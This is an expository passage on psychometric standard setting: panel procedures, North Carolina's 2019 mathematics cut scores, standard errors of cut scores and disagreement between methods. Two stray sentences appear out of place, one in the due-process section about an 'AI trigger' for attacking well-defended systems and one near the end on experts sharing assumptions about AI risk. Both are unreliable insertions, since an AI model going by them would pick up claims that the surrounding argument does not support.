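A committee that the three associations appointed in June 2024 is revising the *Standards* again (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). NCME had asked its members for suggestions in early 2023. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues (2025) report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that about 1,700 invitations brought only 69 usable replies, so the results are weak evidence of what the membership as a whole wants. The new topic respondents requested most often was artificial intelligence, mainly its use in writing questions, supervising online exams and scoring answers.

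The committee was still consulting in 2026. At AERA's annual meeting in Los Angeles from 8 to 12 April, AERA and NCME presented major proposed changes to the operations chapters, which contain the rules on cut scores, and invited members to respond (AERA, 2026). They held a separate session on the applications chapters, including the one on credentials. The previous revision took about five years from the committee's first meeting in 2009 to publication. The 2014 edition remains current until the new text appears.

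## Procedural evidence: how the panel was chosen, trained and recorded

Procedural evidence is the record of who set a cut score and how. Organisers can collect it during the standard-setting meeting, whereas finding out how successful candidates perform at work may take years. Hambleton's *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process* lists twenty questions for anyone planning or reviewing a standard-setting study. Some have no correct answer, including the first, which is whether the organisers considered which groups the panel should represent. Hambleton mainly wants to see that they gave it serious thought.

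### From the purpose to the final ratings

The organisers should begin by telling panelists what the test is for, because the right cut score depends on that purpose. If a school uses the test to find pupils who need extra help, panelists may set a high cut score so that more pupils get it. But if the test decides who receives a diploma, a high cut score harms the pupils who fall below it.

The method has to suit the test. In one method, panelists read whole test booklets and sort them by quality. Hambleton warns that if most of the questions are multiple choice, panelists will just count right answers instead. A trial run can reveal such problems, as well as practical ones. In one study Hambleton worked on, panelists struggled to read photocopies of students' answers and had too little space to sort them. The first attempt to set cut scores for the National Assessment of Educational Progress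 ran out of time, and the organisers had to call 60 panelists back from around the country for a second meeting.

State panels often have 15 to 20 members, enough to include a mix of regions, backgrounds and jobs and to make the result less dependent on any one person. The National Assessment gives 30 percent of its places to members of the public. Expertise and representation can conflict because, as Cizek and colleagues point out, specialists may not think like most teachers or practitioners. Hambleton would also record panelists' qualifications and perhaps their reasons for taking part. Panelists who demanded a seat, or who happen to know the coordinator, may be suspected of having an interest in the result.

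Next, the panelists need a shared understanding of the performance standard. Otherwise each applies their own, and the average of their ratings doesn't represent any one standard. The National Assessment spends more than two days on this step. Cizek and colleagues recommend that a separate committee write the description of the standard beforehand and that policymakers approve it, which stops the panel from changing the meaning of "proficient" while it chooses the cut score.

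Training commonly takes at least a day and includes practice ratings, so that panelists make beginners' mistakes before the ratings count. Panelists should also take some of the test without the answer key, because questions look easier with the answers alongside, and panelists who have only seen them that way may expect too much of candidates.

In the first round, panelists usually rate alone, which keeps a forceful colleague from deciding the result early. Discussion before the next round lets them correct misunderstandings, such as expecting a candidate to do better on hard questions than on easy ones. At some point the organisers may show them what percentage of candidates would pass. Testing specialists disagree about whether and when to do this. Panelists who see pass rates early may aim for one they like, while those who see them late are often reluctant to change their ratings because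 it feels like "playing with the numbers".

Panelists normally fill in one evaluation form after training and another at the end. The first can show that someone has not understood the task while there is still time to explain it again. The second lets panelists object, anonymously if the organisers allow it, to a result they went along with during the meeting.

### What the report should contain

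Perie (2008) wrote *TAC Requirements for Standard Setting Plans and Reports Submitted for K–12 Assessments* for Pennsylvania. It lists what testing contractors should send to a state's technical advisory committee, the experts who advise an education department on its tests. Under these requirements, contractors submit a plan before the workshop and a report afterwards, so the committee can compare what the organisers intended with what they did.

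| What the report should contain | The fault it guards against |
|---|---|
| The intended and actual make-up of the panel, with reasons for any difference | Nobody notices that an important group stayed away. |
| The instructions panelists received | Panelists in different rooms answer different questions. |
| Results after every round, for each table and the whole room | A late swing disappears into the final average. |
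| The pass rates panelists saw, and how they changed their ratings afterwards | Panelists work backwards from a pass rate. |
| Changes to the plan during the workshop | The organisers describe the meeting they planned instead of the one they held. |
| All answers on the evaluation forms, including written comments | The organisers quote only the satisfied panelists. |
| An evaluation of validity, using Kane's three kinds of evidence or Hambleton's questions | A long description of the procedure passes for a justification of the cut score. |

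Perie says that reports often lack the last item. She also prefers the full distribution of panelists' answers to an average, which can hide a dissatisfied minority.

### North Carolina's mathematics tests

North Carolina held a standard setting in Raleigh from 8 to 11 July 2019 for its mathematics tests in grades 3 to 8 and two high school courses. Each test needed three cut scores to divide students into four levels: Not Proficient, Level 3, Level 4 and Level 5. Data Recognition Corporation, the contractor that ran the workshop, published a very full record of it in the *North Carolina General Education Mathematics Assessments Standard Setting 2019 Final Technical Report* (2019). Sixty educators started and 59 finished, in groups of 21, 21 and 17. Only three had attended a standard setting before.

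The panelists used the Bookmark method, in which each receives a booklet of test questions arranged from easiest to hardest and places a bookmark where a student who only just belongs in a level would no longer have a specified chance of answering correctly. In 2013 the state used a two-in-three chance, with an allowance for guessing. Before the 2019 workshop, the contractor found that under this rule, a bookmark on only the sixth page of one high school test's booklet would put about 65 percent of students below the cut score, leaving little room for a lower one. With a one-in-two chance, the figure was under 5 percent, so the state's education department chose that rule. This seems sensible, but before any panelist arrived, it had already changed which cut scores the panel could easily recommend.

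On the first day, the panelists wrote detailed descriptions of the levels, working from short official ones. After training on the second day, 58 of them took a five-question quiz. Everyone got the first and last questions right, but only 70 percent could say which level a student who had mastered the first seven items belonged in. The facilitators went over the answers, especially the answer to that question, before the panelists placed their first bookmarks.

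The department also hired an outside observer, Cizek, whose report, *Observation and Report on North Carolina End-of Grade (3-8), End-of-Course* (2019), describes several departures from the plan. The panelists were supposed to take a released version of the test, but the organisers realised that many had probably seen it already, so they asked the panelists to try a few questions from the booklet instead. Cizek was unsure whether this gave them the same sense of the test's difficulty.

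A more consequential change took place in a parallel workshop, where 40 educators set cut scores for students with severe cognitive disabilities. After three rounds on the grade 6 test, their recommendations would have produced very different results from earlier years. The organisers noticed that many ratings did not fit how students had performed, so the next morning they showed the panelists the percentage of students who had answered each question correctly and let them rate again. Cizek judged the organisers' adjustments reasonable, and panelists found the information helpful. Still, the organisers looked for a problem because the results surprised them, and they might not have looked if the same ratings had produced familiar results.

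### What moved the cut scores

Hambleton reports that discussion between rounds usually brings panelists closer together without changing the cut score much. The results of North Carolina's main workshop partly support this. After the first round, panelists discussed their bookmarks and saw where the cut scores would have to be to reproduce the 2018 results. Eight of the 24 median cut scores then changed. After the second round, panelists saw for the first time what percentage of students their own cut scores would put in each level, and 15 of the 24 changed. In grade 5, they learned that practically no student would reach Level 5, and lowered that cut score from 572 to 561, which about 12 percent of students would reach. They also had another discussion after the second round, so the percentages may not explain the whole change.

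The largest changes came after the panel had finished rating. The table shows the percentage of students who would have been Not Proficient at each stage.

| Grade | Panel, round 1 | Panel, round 3 | Table leaders | Final | 2018 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 | 21.1 | 35.5 | 36 | 35.0 |
| 4 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 35.8 | 43 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 40 | 40.1 |
| 6 | 18.1 | 28.2 | 41.0 | 41 | 47.1 |
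| 7 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42 | 48.2 |

On the last afternoon, twelve panelists who had served as table leaders met to make the results more consistent from grade to grade. The facilitator proposed a set of changes, which they accepted. The department then changed 13 of the 24 cut scores again, arguing that the table leaders would probably have gone further if they had had more time. It also wanted to send schools a consistent signal from one year to the next. The State Board of Education approved the final cut scores on 8 August.

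The department kept only four of the panel's 24 third-round cut scores. Four of the final scores were higher than any panelist had recommended in the third round, although at least one panelist had gone that high earlier. The department was entitled to change the scores, and the facilitators had warned the table leaders that it might. But the final scores in grades 3 to 5 depend at least as much on the 2018 results as on the panel's judgments, so the panel's careful work is only weak evidence for them. The 2018 results are not very strong support either, because the state had created Level 3 statistically after its previous panel had finished.

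The workshop was not an experiment, so it can't show how much training or the choice of panelists affected the result. The first-round ratings suggest that the choice of panelists could matter. For the boundary between Not Proficient and Level 3 in grade 4, individual recommendations ran from 521 to 547, with a median of 538. A cut score of 538 would have made 17 percent of students Not Proficient, compared with 43 percent at 547, so a panel of people like its strictest member would have placed more than twice as many students in that category. Perie suggests recruiting two panels of twelve instead of one of 24 and running them at the same time. Comparing their cut scores would show how much the result depends on who attends, which is a question for internal evidence.

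The wording of the level descriptions may also affect cut scores. Hambleton cites a 1998 study by Craig Mills and Richard Jaeger in which descriptions tied to a particular test seemed to lead to lower cut scores than general ones, but he calls for replication.

### What the panelists thought

The main text of Data Recognition Corporation's report gives panelists' responses to six statements about the workshop, and between 95 and 100 percent agreed with each. The complete answers at the back of the report include more disagreement. Seventeen of the 59 panelists disagreed that the level descriptions were clear, even though the panelists had written the detailed ones themselves, and 21 disagreed that they had enough time to read and understand them. Perie asks for the distribution of answers because an average can obscure this kind of disagreement. The average answer on clarity was 2.81 out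 of 4, which looks acceptable.

Panelists also rated their confidence in individual cut scores. Of the 20 who did so for Level 3 in grade 4, 16 were mostly or very confident. They filled in the form before the table leaders met, when the cut score was 539. The board adopted 547, so these ratings do not measure the panelists' confidence in the adopted score.

Cizek's verdict is similarly limited, because he assessed the workshop's recommendations and the department then changed more than half of them. Six days after the workshop, he concluded that the recommended cut scores were "valid and reliable estimates" of appropriate ones, unless the panelists' evaluations, which he had not yet seen, indicated otherwise. He also advised the department on testing, which helped him spot departures from the plan but made him less independent than an outsider.

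### Does a fair process justify its result?

Cizek compares standard setting to due process, which has two parts in American law. Procedural due process requires the authorities to follow an open, systematic process that they announced in advance and apply to everyone alike. Substantive due process requires the decision itself to be fundamentally fair. Cizek and colleagues concede that his definition of standard setting covers only the procedural part.

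Critics of relying on procedure see its main weakness as that a good procedure can still produce a wrong cut score, just as a fair trial can convict an innocent person. They therefore consider a good procedure necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" may be too strong, since a board that picked a cut score carelessly might be lucky, and later evidence about the people it licensed might support the choice. Until then, the board has no reason to trust the cut score.

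The reply is that a panel has no true cut score to find, unlike a trial, which has a fact to get right. Morgan (2010) defends standard setting along these lines in *Best Practices for Setting Placement Cut Scores in Postsecondary Education*, a paper on college placement tests. Like Gene Glass's opponents, Morgan accepts that different panelists might have produced a different number, but holds that a planned and repeatable process keeps their judgement from being capricious. A college can also calculate how likely students with each score are to pass a course. These calculations leave out the content of the test, so Morgan would use them mainly to check a panel's cut score afterwards.

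The reply works for choices between cut scores that are about equally defensible. If nothing else favours 545 over 546, a fair procedure is as good a way to choose as any. The reply works less well for choosing between 539 and 547 in grade 4, because a cut score of 547 classifies more than twice as many students as Not Proficient. Those two cut scores don't become equally good because there is no true one, and a parent could reasonably ask for evidence about what students who score 543 can do.

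Procedure helps least when the performance standard is poorly defined. North Carolina's descriptions required "sufficient" understanding for Level 3, "thorough" for Level 4 and "comprehensive" for Level 5. In grade 8, the panel set the Level 5 cut score at 568, which about one student in a thousand would have reached. The department lowered it to 555, which about one in twenty would reach, and maintained that its revised cut scores still reflected comprehensive understanding. If that description fits both scores, it can't have helped much in choosing either, and more training or another round of ratings would not have changed that.

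A good procedure can expose a vague standard, as when 17 panelists complained that the descriptions were unclear. But panelists who talk long enough may settle on a shared reading that the policymakers never intended. Their ratings then converge, their complaints stop, and the record looks better than if they had kept disagreeing. A careful panel would face the same difficulty with an AI trigger that depends on attacking "many" well-defended systems. It would do better to send the description back to the policymakers before rating anything, but Hambleton's twenty questions don't cover whether a panel is free to do that.

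## Internal evidence: how much the cut score would change with another panel

The standard error of the cut score estimates how much the cut score would vary if the organisers repeated the standard setting with different panelists. If a cut score of 70 percent has a standard error of 2 points, about two-thirds of repeat exercises would produce a cut score within 2 points of the long-run average. The standard error can be much smaller than the disagreement among individual panelists, because combining many people's ratings smooths out much of that disagreement. In North Carolina, grade 4 panelists' first-round recommendations for one cut score were up to 26 scale points apart.

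### Estimating the error from one panel

The simplest estimate uses the spread of the panelists' individual cut scores. Suppose that n panelists judge independently and that their cut scores have a standard deviation of σ, and so a variance of σ². Variances of independent quantities add up, so the sum of the n cut scores has a variance of nσ². The panel's cut score is that sum divided by n. Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, and the square root of this is the standard error:

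standard error = σ / √n

Kaftandjieva (2004), in *Standard Setting*, gives an example in which 15 judges independently chose cut scores between 80 and 96. Their average was 89 and their standard deviation was 5.6, so the standard error was 5.6/√15, or 1.44. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of judges, so halving it would take 60 such judges. Most of the recommendations Kaftandjieva collects call for between 5 and 15.

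The formula works only if panelists' ratings are independent, and they aren't once the panelists have discussed them. Discussion usually brings the ratings closer together, which lowers σ and therefore the calculated error. But another panel's discussion might have led to a different cut score. The organisers can avoid this problem by using the first-round ratings, although the cut score from those ratings is not the one that will be adopted. They can also split the panelists at random into groups that don't confer with one another, and treat each group's cut score as one observation.

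Showing panelists how candidates performed has a similar effect. Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, studied 18 panels for three medical licensing exams. Panelists' judgments generally moved closer together after they saw the data. The cut score changed significantly in every panel, and in most exercises the failure rate changed by enough to matter. This convergence may be more repeatable than convergence through discussion, since organisers could show another panel the same data but could not reproduce the discussion.

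### Estimating the error from two panels

Two panels that work separately provide a direct estimate. Suppose they recommend cut scores that differ by D, and the organisers adopt the average. Each panel is D/2 away from the average, so the squared distances add up to 2 × (D/2)², or D²/2. To estimate a variance from two observations, one divides this sum by 2 − 1, which leaves it unchanged. The standard deviation is therefore D/√2. Dividing by √2 again, because the adopted score is an average of two, gives

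standard error = D / 2

If two panels recommend 66 and 72, the adopted cut score is their mean, 69, and its standard error is half their difference, 3. Brennan (2002) sets out the proof in *Estimated Standard Error of a Mean When There are only two Observations*. He first provided it in the 1990s for work on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, in which two groups of raters each judged half of the items.

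Brennan also describes the range between the two panels' cut scores as a 68 percent confidence interval. That percentage is too high when the two panels are the only evidence of how much panels vary. Each panel's cut score is equally likely to fall above or below the median for all possible panels, so the range between two panels contains that median only half the time. Two panels can also agree by luck, so a small D is weak evidence that another panel would set a similar cut score unless results from more panels support it.

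### Separating the sources of error

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for dividing the variation in ratings among its sources. Researchers have applied it to cut scores since at least *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures* (1980), and Tavakol, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid reliability assessment of Angoff standard setting*, offer an online tool that does the calculation. For an Angoff exercise with P panels, N panelists in total and I items, the formula is

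(standard error)² = σ²(panel)/P + σ²(panelist)/N + σ²(panelist × item)/(N × I)

The panelist variance measures how much stricter some panelists are than others across the whole test. The panelist-by-item variance covers disagreements about particular items, as when a cardiologist expects more than her colleagues on questions about the heart. The panel variance measures how much whole panels differ beyond what their members' individual differences would explain, for instance because they had different facilitators or one had a persuasive member.

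Suppose that, on a percentage scale, the panelist variance is 36, the panelist-by-item variance is 144 and the panel variance is 9. The test has 60 items. With one panel of ten people, the squared error is

9/1 + 36/10 + 144/600 = 9 + 3.6 + 0.24 = 12.84

so the standard error is about 3.6 points. If the same ten people form two panels of five, the panel term falls to 4.5, the total to 8.34 and the standard error to about 2.9. Leaving out the panel term gives 3.84 and a standard error of only 2.0, which is also what σ/√n would give.

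An organiser with a single panel can easily make this mistake, because one panel's ratings contain no information about how panels differ. Adding panelists to the same room does not reduce the panel variance of 9, which is small next to 36 and 144. With twenty people in one room, the standard error of the cut score would be 3.3, compared with 2.0 if the same twenty were split among four separate rooms. Even with a thousand people in one room, the standard error would not fall below 3.

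The formula has no term for differences between items, because the cut score applies to a particular test with 60 fixed items, and panelists ought to rate hard items lower than easy ones. Clauser, Kane and Clauser (2019), in *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, show that variation between items does add error unless the panel's average ratings match the items' actual difficulty. They analyse the problem in two ways and conclude both times that organisers should not simply ignore it. In the example, if the panel's average rating of an item were typically wrong by 10 points, in a random direction, this would add 100/60 to the squared error and raise the standard error from 3.6 to 3.8.

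### What happens when several panels set the same cut score

Organisers rarely convene several panels because experts' time is expensive. In *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014) used data from six exercises with three panels each. In some exercises, the choice of panel made almost no difference, but in four of the six, differences between panels made up a large part of the total error. They conclude that the variability within a single panel is best seen as a lower bound on how much the cut score would vary if the organisers repeated the exercise.

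Pitoniak (2002), in *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, compared two panels that used the Direct Consensus method to set a cut score for the American accountants' licensing exam. In this method, panelists decide how many questions in each group a barely qualified candidate should get right, then try to agree on a total. One panel settled on 34 correct answers and the other on 30, a difference of 7 percent of the questions. Pitoniak estimated that 27 percent of candidates would pass under the higher score and 35 percent under the lower. By Brennan's formula, the average of the two cut scores would have a standard error of 3.5 percent of the questions.

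That gap may partly reflect differences other than panel membership. The panels worked with slightly different versions of the test, and one of them had already spent the morning on another method. Two panels agreed more closely in an earlier study that Pitoniak describes. Their cut scores were within one point of each other by Direct Consensus and three points apart by the Angoff method.

A much larger comparison comes from British medical schools, which set their own passing scores. For *Variability in passing standards for graduation-level knowledge questions across UK Medical Schools*, Taylor, Gurnell and colleagues sent the schools a common set of multiple-choice questions to include in their exams for students near graduation. The schools then set standards as usual, with either the Angoff method or the similar Ebel method.

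| | 2013/14 | 2014/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Schools compared | 19 | 26 |
| Common questions | 55 | 60 |
| Lowest passing score | 52.0% | 48.1% |
| Gap between lowest and highest | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |
| Range covered by the middle half of schools | 5.7 points | 6.5 points |

The gap between the lowest and highest passing scores depends heavily on one or two unusual schools, so the range of the middle half is a better measure of how much the schools differ. If the passing scores followed a bell curve, that range would correspond to a standard deviation of 4 or 5 points. School representatives had earlier suggested that a gap of 4 points between the strictest and most lenient schools would matter educationally.

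To illustrate the effect, Taylor and colleagues assumed that 3 percent of students score within each 5-point band above the lowest passing score. In a school of 200 students, 18 who passed by the most lenient school's standard in 2013/14 would then have failed by the strictest school's. In 2014/15, the number would have been 30. The common questions made up only about a third of each exam, and students can usually retake it, so fewer would have lost their chance to become doctors.

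Schools that were strict in the first year tended to be strict in the second (the correlation was 0.57 for the 18 schools with data from both), so the differences between schools don't come only from chance in who joined each panel. A school that repeated the exercise with other staff of its own might get much the same passing score and conclude that its standard was secure, although a panel from another school would have chosen a different one. If a passing score is supposed to represent what every new doctor in the country needs to know, the panels should come from the whole country.

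The same problem has appeared in clinical exams. MacDougall (2015), in *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices across UK undergraduate medicine*, describes a study in which five schools used the Angoff method on the same six-station exam and set markedly different pass marks. The researchers suggested that the schools had different ideas of minimal competence, but MacDougall replies that the method could equally be at fault. The remedy depends on the cause, because schools that disagree about the performance standard need to settle that first, whereas a better method would help if they share a standard but translate it badly into a pass mark.

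### How large an error matters

Testing specialists usually compare the standard error of the cut score with the standard error of measurement, which is how much one candidate's score would vary over repeated testing. The two errors are independent, so the squares of their standard errors add. If the standard error of the cut score is a fraction r of the standard error of measurement, the total standard error is √(1 + r²) times the standard error of measurement.

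Kaftandjieva cites a rule of thumb that r, the standard error of the cut score divided by the standard error of measurement, should be less than a half. At a half, uncertainty in the cut score makes the total error about 12 percent larger than the standard error of measurement alone (√1.25 ≈ 1.12). A stricter rule sets the limit at a quarter, where the increase is about 3 percent. In Kaftandjieva's example with 15 judges, the standard error of measurement was 8.7 and r was 0.17, so the cut score met both limits.

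On the 60-item test above, a candidate who would get 70 percent right in the long run has a standard error of measurement of roughly √(0.7 × 0.3/60), or 5.9 percentage points, due to luck in answering individual questions. Suppose candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 76 and a standard deviation of 12, so that 69 percent pass with a cut score of 70. The table shows the effect of a shift of one standard error.

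| Design | Standard error of the cut score | r | Added total error | Pass rate if the cut score were one standard error higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel of ten, leaving out the panel term | 2.0 | 0.33 | 5% | 63% or 75% |
| Two panels of five | 2.9 | 0.49 | 11% | 60% or 77% |
| One panel of ten | 3.6 | 0.61 | 17% | 58% or 79% |

With one panel, the cut score fails the more lenient rule, but if the organisers left out the panel term, they would think it had passed comfortably. About a third of repeat exercises would give a cut score more than one standard error from the long-run average, so the pass rates in the last row are not extremes.

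The rules of thumb are also too lenient in two ways. Kaftandjieva points out that a cut score can satisfy them merely because the test is unreliable. If the standard error of measurement were 12 points instead of 5.9, r would fall from 0.61 to 0.30 without any improvement in the cut score. The calculation also treats the two errors as doing the same kind of harm. Errors of measurement raise some candidates' scores and lower others', so they partly cancel out in the pass rate. An error in the cut score affects all candidates in the same direction at every sitting until somebody changes it. An extra 12 percent of uncertainty about one person's result may be tolerable, but the same error in this example would move the pass rate by about nine points.

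### Whether a panelist's ratings fit together

A panelist's estimates should be consistent with one another, so that harder questions get lower ratings. In *Logical Consistency of the Angoff Method of Standard Setting*, DeMauro and Powers (1993) treat logical consistency as a minimum requirement that almost everyone might accept, whatever else they think of the method.

The usual check is to correlate a panelist's ratings with the percentage of candidates who answered each item correctly. Strong candidates raise those percentages, so panelists' ratings should normally be lower. The results of candidates near the cut score are a fairer comparison.

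Panelists have often done poorly on such checks. *Intra standard setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* describes earlier findings that they overestimate how students will do on difficult questions and underestimate how they will do on easy ones. Whether this distorts the cut score depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a barely qualified candidate has a 30 percent chance on each hard question and a 90 percent chance on each easy one, but panelists estimate 40 and 80 percent. On a test with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel and the cut score is the correct 60 percent. If three-quarters of the questions are easy, the cut score is 70 percent when it should be 75. If all the panelists share this tendency, a larger panel or a second one won't reveal it.

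Panelists can use performance data to correct their estimates. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) note in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise* that panelists have considerable difficulty making accurate judgements without it. Some specialists regard this as a fatal flaw in the Angoff method, while others think it proper for panelists to take the data into account. A high correlation between the estimates and item difficulty is much less impressive after panelists have seen the difficulties, because they could have copied them.

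Another check is to divide the items into easy and hard sets, or into multiple-choice and written questions, and set a cut score from each. The raw percentages should differ, since a barely qualified candidate will get more of the easy questions right, but the cut scores should be about the same once converted to a common ability scale. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, tested this for the Bookmark method by giving panelists easier and harder booklets, and the cut scores did not match. Panelists with a fixed level of competence in mind would have placed their bookmarks much further into the easy booklet than into the hard one.

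A panelist may also change their mind over time. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, had two panels of psychiatrists rate the same 50 exam questions, six months apart. Agreement within each panel was good, with a reliability of 0.82 for the first panel of seven and 0.81 for the second panel of five. But only three people took part both times, too few to establish much, and their earlier and later ratings correlated at just 0.59, 0.66 and 0.74. The correlations also don't show whether the raters' cut scores moved, only how consistently they ordered the questions. Kaftandjieva gives an example of two raters whose ratings correlate perfectly but never match, because one is always three levels stricter.

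These inconsistencies matter less if they cancel out across the panel. In *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, Wyse (2009) used data from the National Assessment to compare the cut scores that panelists' ratings produced with those the panelists apparently intended. The discrepancy could greatly change the percentage of students above the cut score for some individual panelists, but the effect for whole groups was mostly small. It was larger at the basic level with both methods studied.

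### When a panel agrees on a mistake

The panel in Pitoniak's study that chose 34 would have looked very reliable on its own. Its eight members' final cut scores ranged only from 33 to 35, so σ/√n could not have exceeded 0.4 of a point. But the other panel's cut score was four points lower. Some members of the stricter panel had thought that candidates were supposed to get about 75 percent of the questions right, apparently because they took this to be the exam's policy. The facilitators discovered the misunderstanding only late in the session, after it had affected the result. They dealt with it much earlier with the other panel.

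A dominant member can produce the same false precision. Suppose ten panelists' first ratings have a standard deviation of 6, which gives a standard error of 1.9. One of them, a respected head of department, then argues for 75, and all ten move to within a point of it. The calculated error falls to about 0.3 or less, although the panel has learned only what the head of department thinks. This is a reason for organisers to report the first-round ratings. The 1999 *Standards*, which Cizek and colleagues reprint, also told test makers to report how far their experts agreed and how they might have influenced one another.

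Because a second panel would have different members, it would probably reveal the head of department's influence, but not a mistake that both panels shared. If the facilitators had never noticed the belief about 75 percent, both of Pitoniak's panels might have acted on it and agreed closely. Gaps in panelists' knowledge could also lead both panels to the same mistake. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 items before rating them, and found that judges gave significantly lower ratings to the items they had answered incorrectly. Part of this difference may be reasonable, because those items may have been harder. But if most specialists in a field have forgotten some basic science that new graduates know well, successive panels will expect too little of candidates on it. Experts who agree about the risks of AI may likewise share a faulty assumption.

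Disagreement within a panel is not always a bad sign. Kaftandjieva attributes it to different conceptions of mastery, readings of the performance standard and values. Training should reduce misreadings, but organisers who invite both hospital managers and patients should expect them to disagree about how cautious to be. Inviting only managers could reduce the spread, but the cut score would then represent only the managers' view. A varied panel can still produce a repeatable average if it is large enough and other panels would have a similar mix of people.

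Kaftandjieva writes that consistency does not guarantee a valid cut score, but that inconsistency can seriously damage the score's credibility. If one panel recommends 67 percent and a comparable panel recommends 74, a candidate who scored 70 would pass under the first and fail under the second. A board that adopts 74 owes that candidate a reason for preferring the stricter panel, but the panels' ratings don't provide one.

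## What disagreement between standard-setting methods shows

The board could look for such a reason by applying a second standard-setting method to the same test and seeing whether it gives a similar cut score. This counts as external evidence in Kane's scheme. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011) point out in *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* that boards often turn to it because they have no comparable exam to check their cut score against. If the two methods give cut scores of 67 and 68, the board can be a little more confident in both, but the results are usually further apart than that.

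### Jaeger's review

In 1989 Richard Jaeger reviewed 12 studies that had applied different methods to the same tests, which gave him 32 contrasts. Linn (2003) reports in *Performance Standards* that the strictest method failed between 1.00 and 29.75 times as many people as the most lenient, with a median of 2.74. For the cut scores themselves, Kaftandjieva gives ratios from 1 to 42, with an average of 5.30. That average is misleading because the single ratio of 42 contributes a quarter of the total. *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) reports a median ratio of only about 1.5.

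In one of the studies Jaeger reviewed, separate samples of Kansas teachers used four methods on a 60-question reading test for eighth graders and arrived at cut scores of 28, 39, 43 and 48. The highest cut score is only 1.7 times the lowest, but it would have failed about 29 percent of students, compared with about 2 percent at the lowest.

Some of these gaps probably came from the panels rather than the methods. In another Jaeger study, from 1980, separate panels of teachers, administrators and counsellors set passing scores for a North Carolina mathematics test. The failure rate would have been 14 percent under the most lenient panel and 71 percent under the strictest.

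Bontempo and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the method by measuring how far each method's cut score was from the Angoff method's, using more than ninety comparisons from ten articles. The average difference was almost exactly zero, and results from the same method varied at least as much as results from different ones. Their conclusion that testing organisations could choose a method mainly for its convenience goes too far, because the average would also be zero if large differences in both directions cancelled out, and a board that runs one method once gets one of those differences. They also concede that ten articles are too few for firm conclusions. Their results do suggest that a method's name is a poor guide to how strict it will be.

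### Kentucky's three methods

Jaeger advised boards to use several methods and consider all the results. Few do, because of the cost, but Kentucky did so when it introduced a new state test in 2000. The test covered six subjects at elementary, middle and high school, making 18 tests in all, and sorted students into four levels: novice, apprentice, proficient and distinguished. The state used the Bookmark method, the contrasting-groups method (teachers classify students they know, and organisers compare the groups' scores) and the Jaeger-Mills method (panelists judge students' work). Committees of teachers then studied the three sets of results and recommended final cut scores to the State Board of Education. Green, Trimble and Lewis described the exercise in 2003, and Linn gives the percentage of students who would have been proficient or above. These are the elementary school figures:

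| Subject | Bookmark | Contrasting groups | Jaeger-Mills | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 56.5 | 29.4 | 15.3 | 57.2 |
| Mathematics | 35.2 | 19.5 | 20.7 | 31.2 |
| Science | 35.4 | 24.5 | 4.7 | 35.9 |
| Social studies | 48.4 | 27.2 | 4.5 | 39.8 |
| Arts and humanities | 15.3 | 24.8 | 11.0 | 13.3 |
| Practical living | 44.8 | 24.7 | 16.4 | 45.4 |

In social studies, nearly half the children were proficient by one method and fewer than one in twenty by another. Jaeger-Mills was the strictest method, or tied for strictest, on 17 of the 18 tests. Of the other two methods, Bookmark was more lenient than contrasting groups on 12 tests and stricter on 6.

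Linn treats the three methods as a sample of all the methods Kentucky might have used, so the standard deviation of their results estimates the error from choosing just one. That standard deviation ranged from 4 to 26 percentage points. (Linn gives the average as 10.8, but the 18 figures in the article's tables average 12.9.) Even 4 points was large compared with the yearly improvement that federal law was about to require of schools.

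On 16 of the 18 tests, the committees' cut scores classified more students as proficient than the average of the three methods would have. Their results were closest to Bookmark's on 12 tests, to contrasting groups' on 6 and to Jaeger-Mills's on none. On six tests, the committees' cut scores were slightly more lenient than those from all three methods.

The percentages don't show why. The committees may have found a fault in the Jaeger-Mills judgements, or they may have been reluctant to announce that 4.5 percent of children were proficient in social studies. Only a fault in the judgements would be a reason to think the lenient cut scores matched the description of "proficient" better.

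### Does disagreement mean error?

Two methods that translate the same performance standard into a score on the same test should give about the same score. If they don't, at least one has apparently mistranslated the standard. Gene Glass drew this conclusion in 1978 and called the discrepancies "virtually damning" for the technical work behind them. Ronald Hambleton replied that nobody should expect similar results when the procedures and the directions to the judges differ. Kaftandjieva finds this reassuring but irrelevant, since customers expect the same five apples to weigh the same even when shops use different scales.

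Hambleton is right that methods can disagree even when every judgement is correct. Suppose teachers classify every student correctly and a barely proficient student scores 60. Students who are not proficient average 40, and proficient students average 70. One version of the contrasting-groups method puts the cut score halfway between the two averages, at 55, while an Angoff panel with perfect judgement would put it at 60.

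But someone who scores 57 is still proficient under one method and not under the other, so the school needs a reason to prefer one of them. Explaining why the methods disagree can help it choose. Here, the halfway point depends on how weak the weakest students are, which has nothing to do with what "proficient" means, so the school has a reason to prefer the other method.

Another example is the Nedelsky method, in which panelists cross out the wrong answers that a barely qualified candidate would recognise and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. The chance of success is then 50 percent with two answers left and 100 percent with one, so a panelist who thinks it is 80 percent cannot record that. Shepard notes this restriction in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* and reports that studies consistently found lower standards with this method than with others in which panelists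 judge the questions. A board whose Nedelsky result is well below its Angoff result therefore has good reason to doubt the Nedelsky figure.

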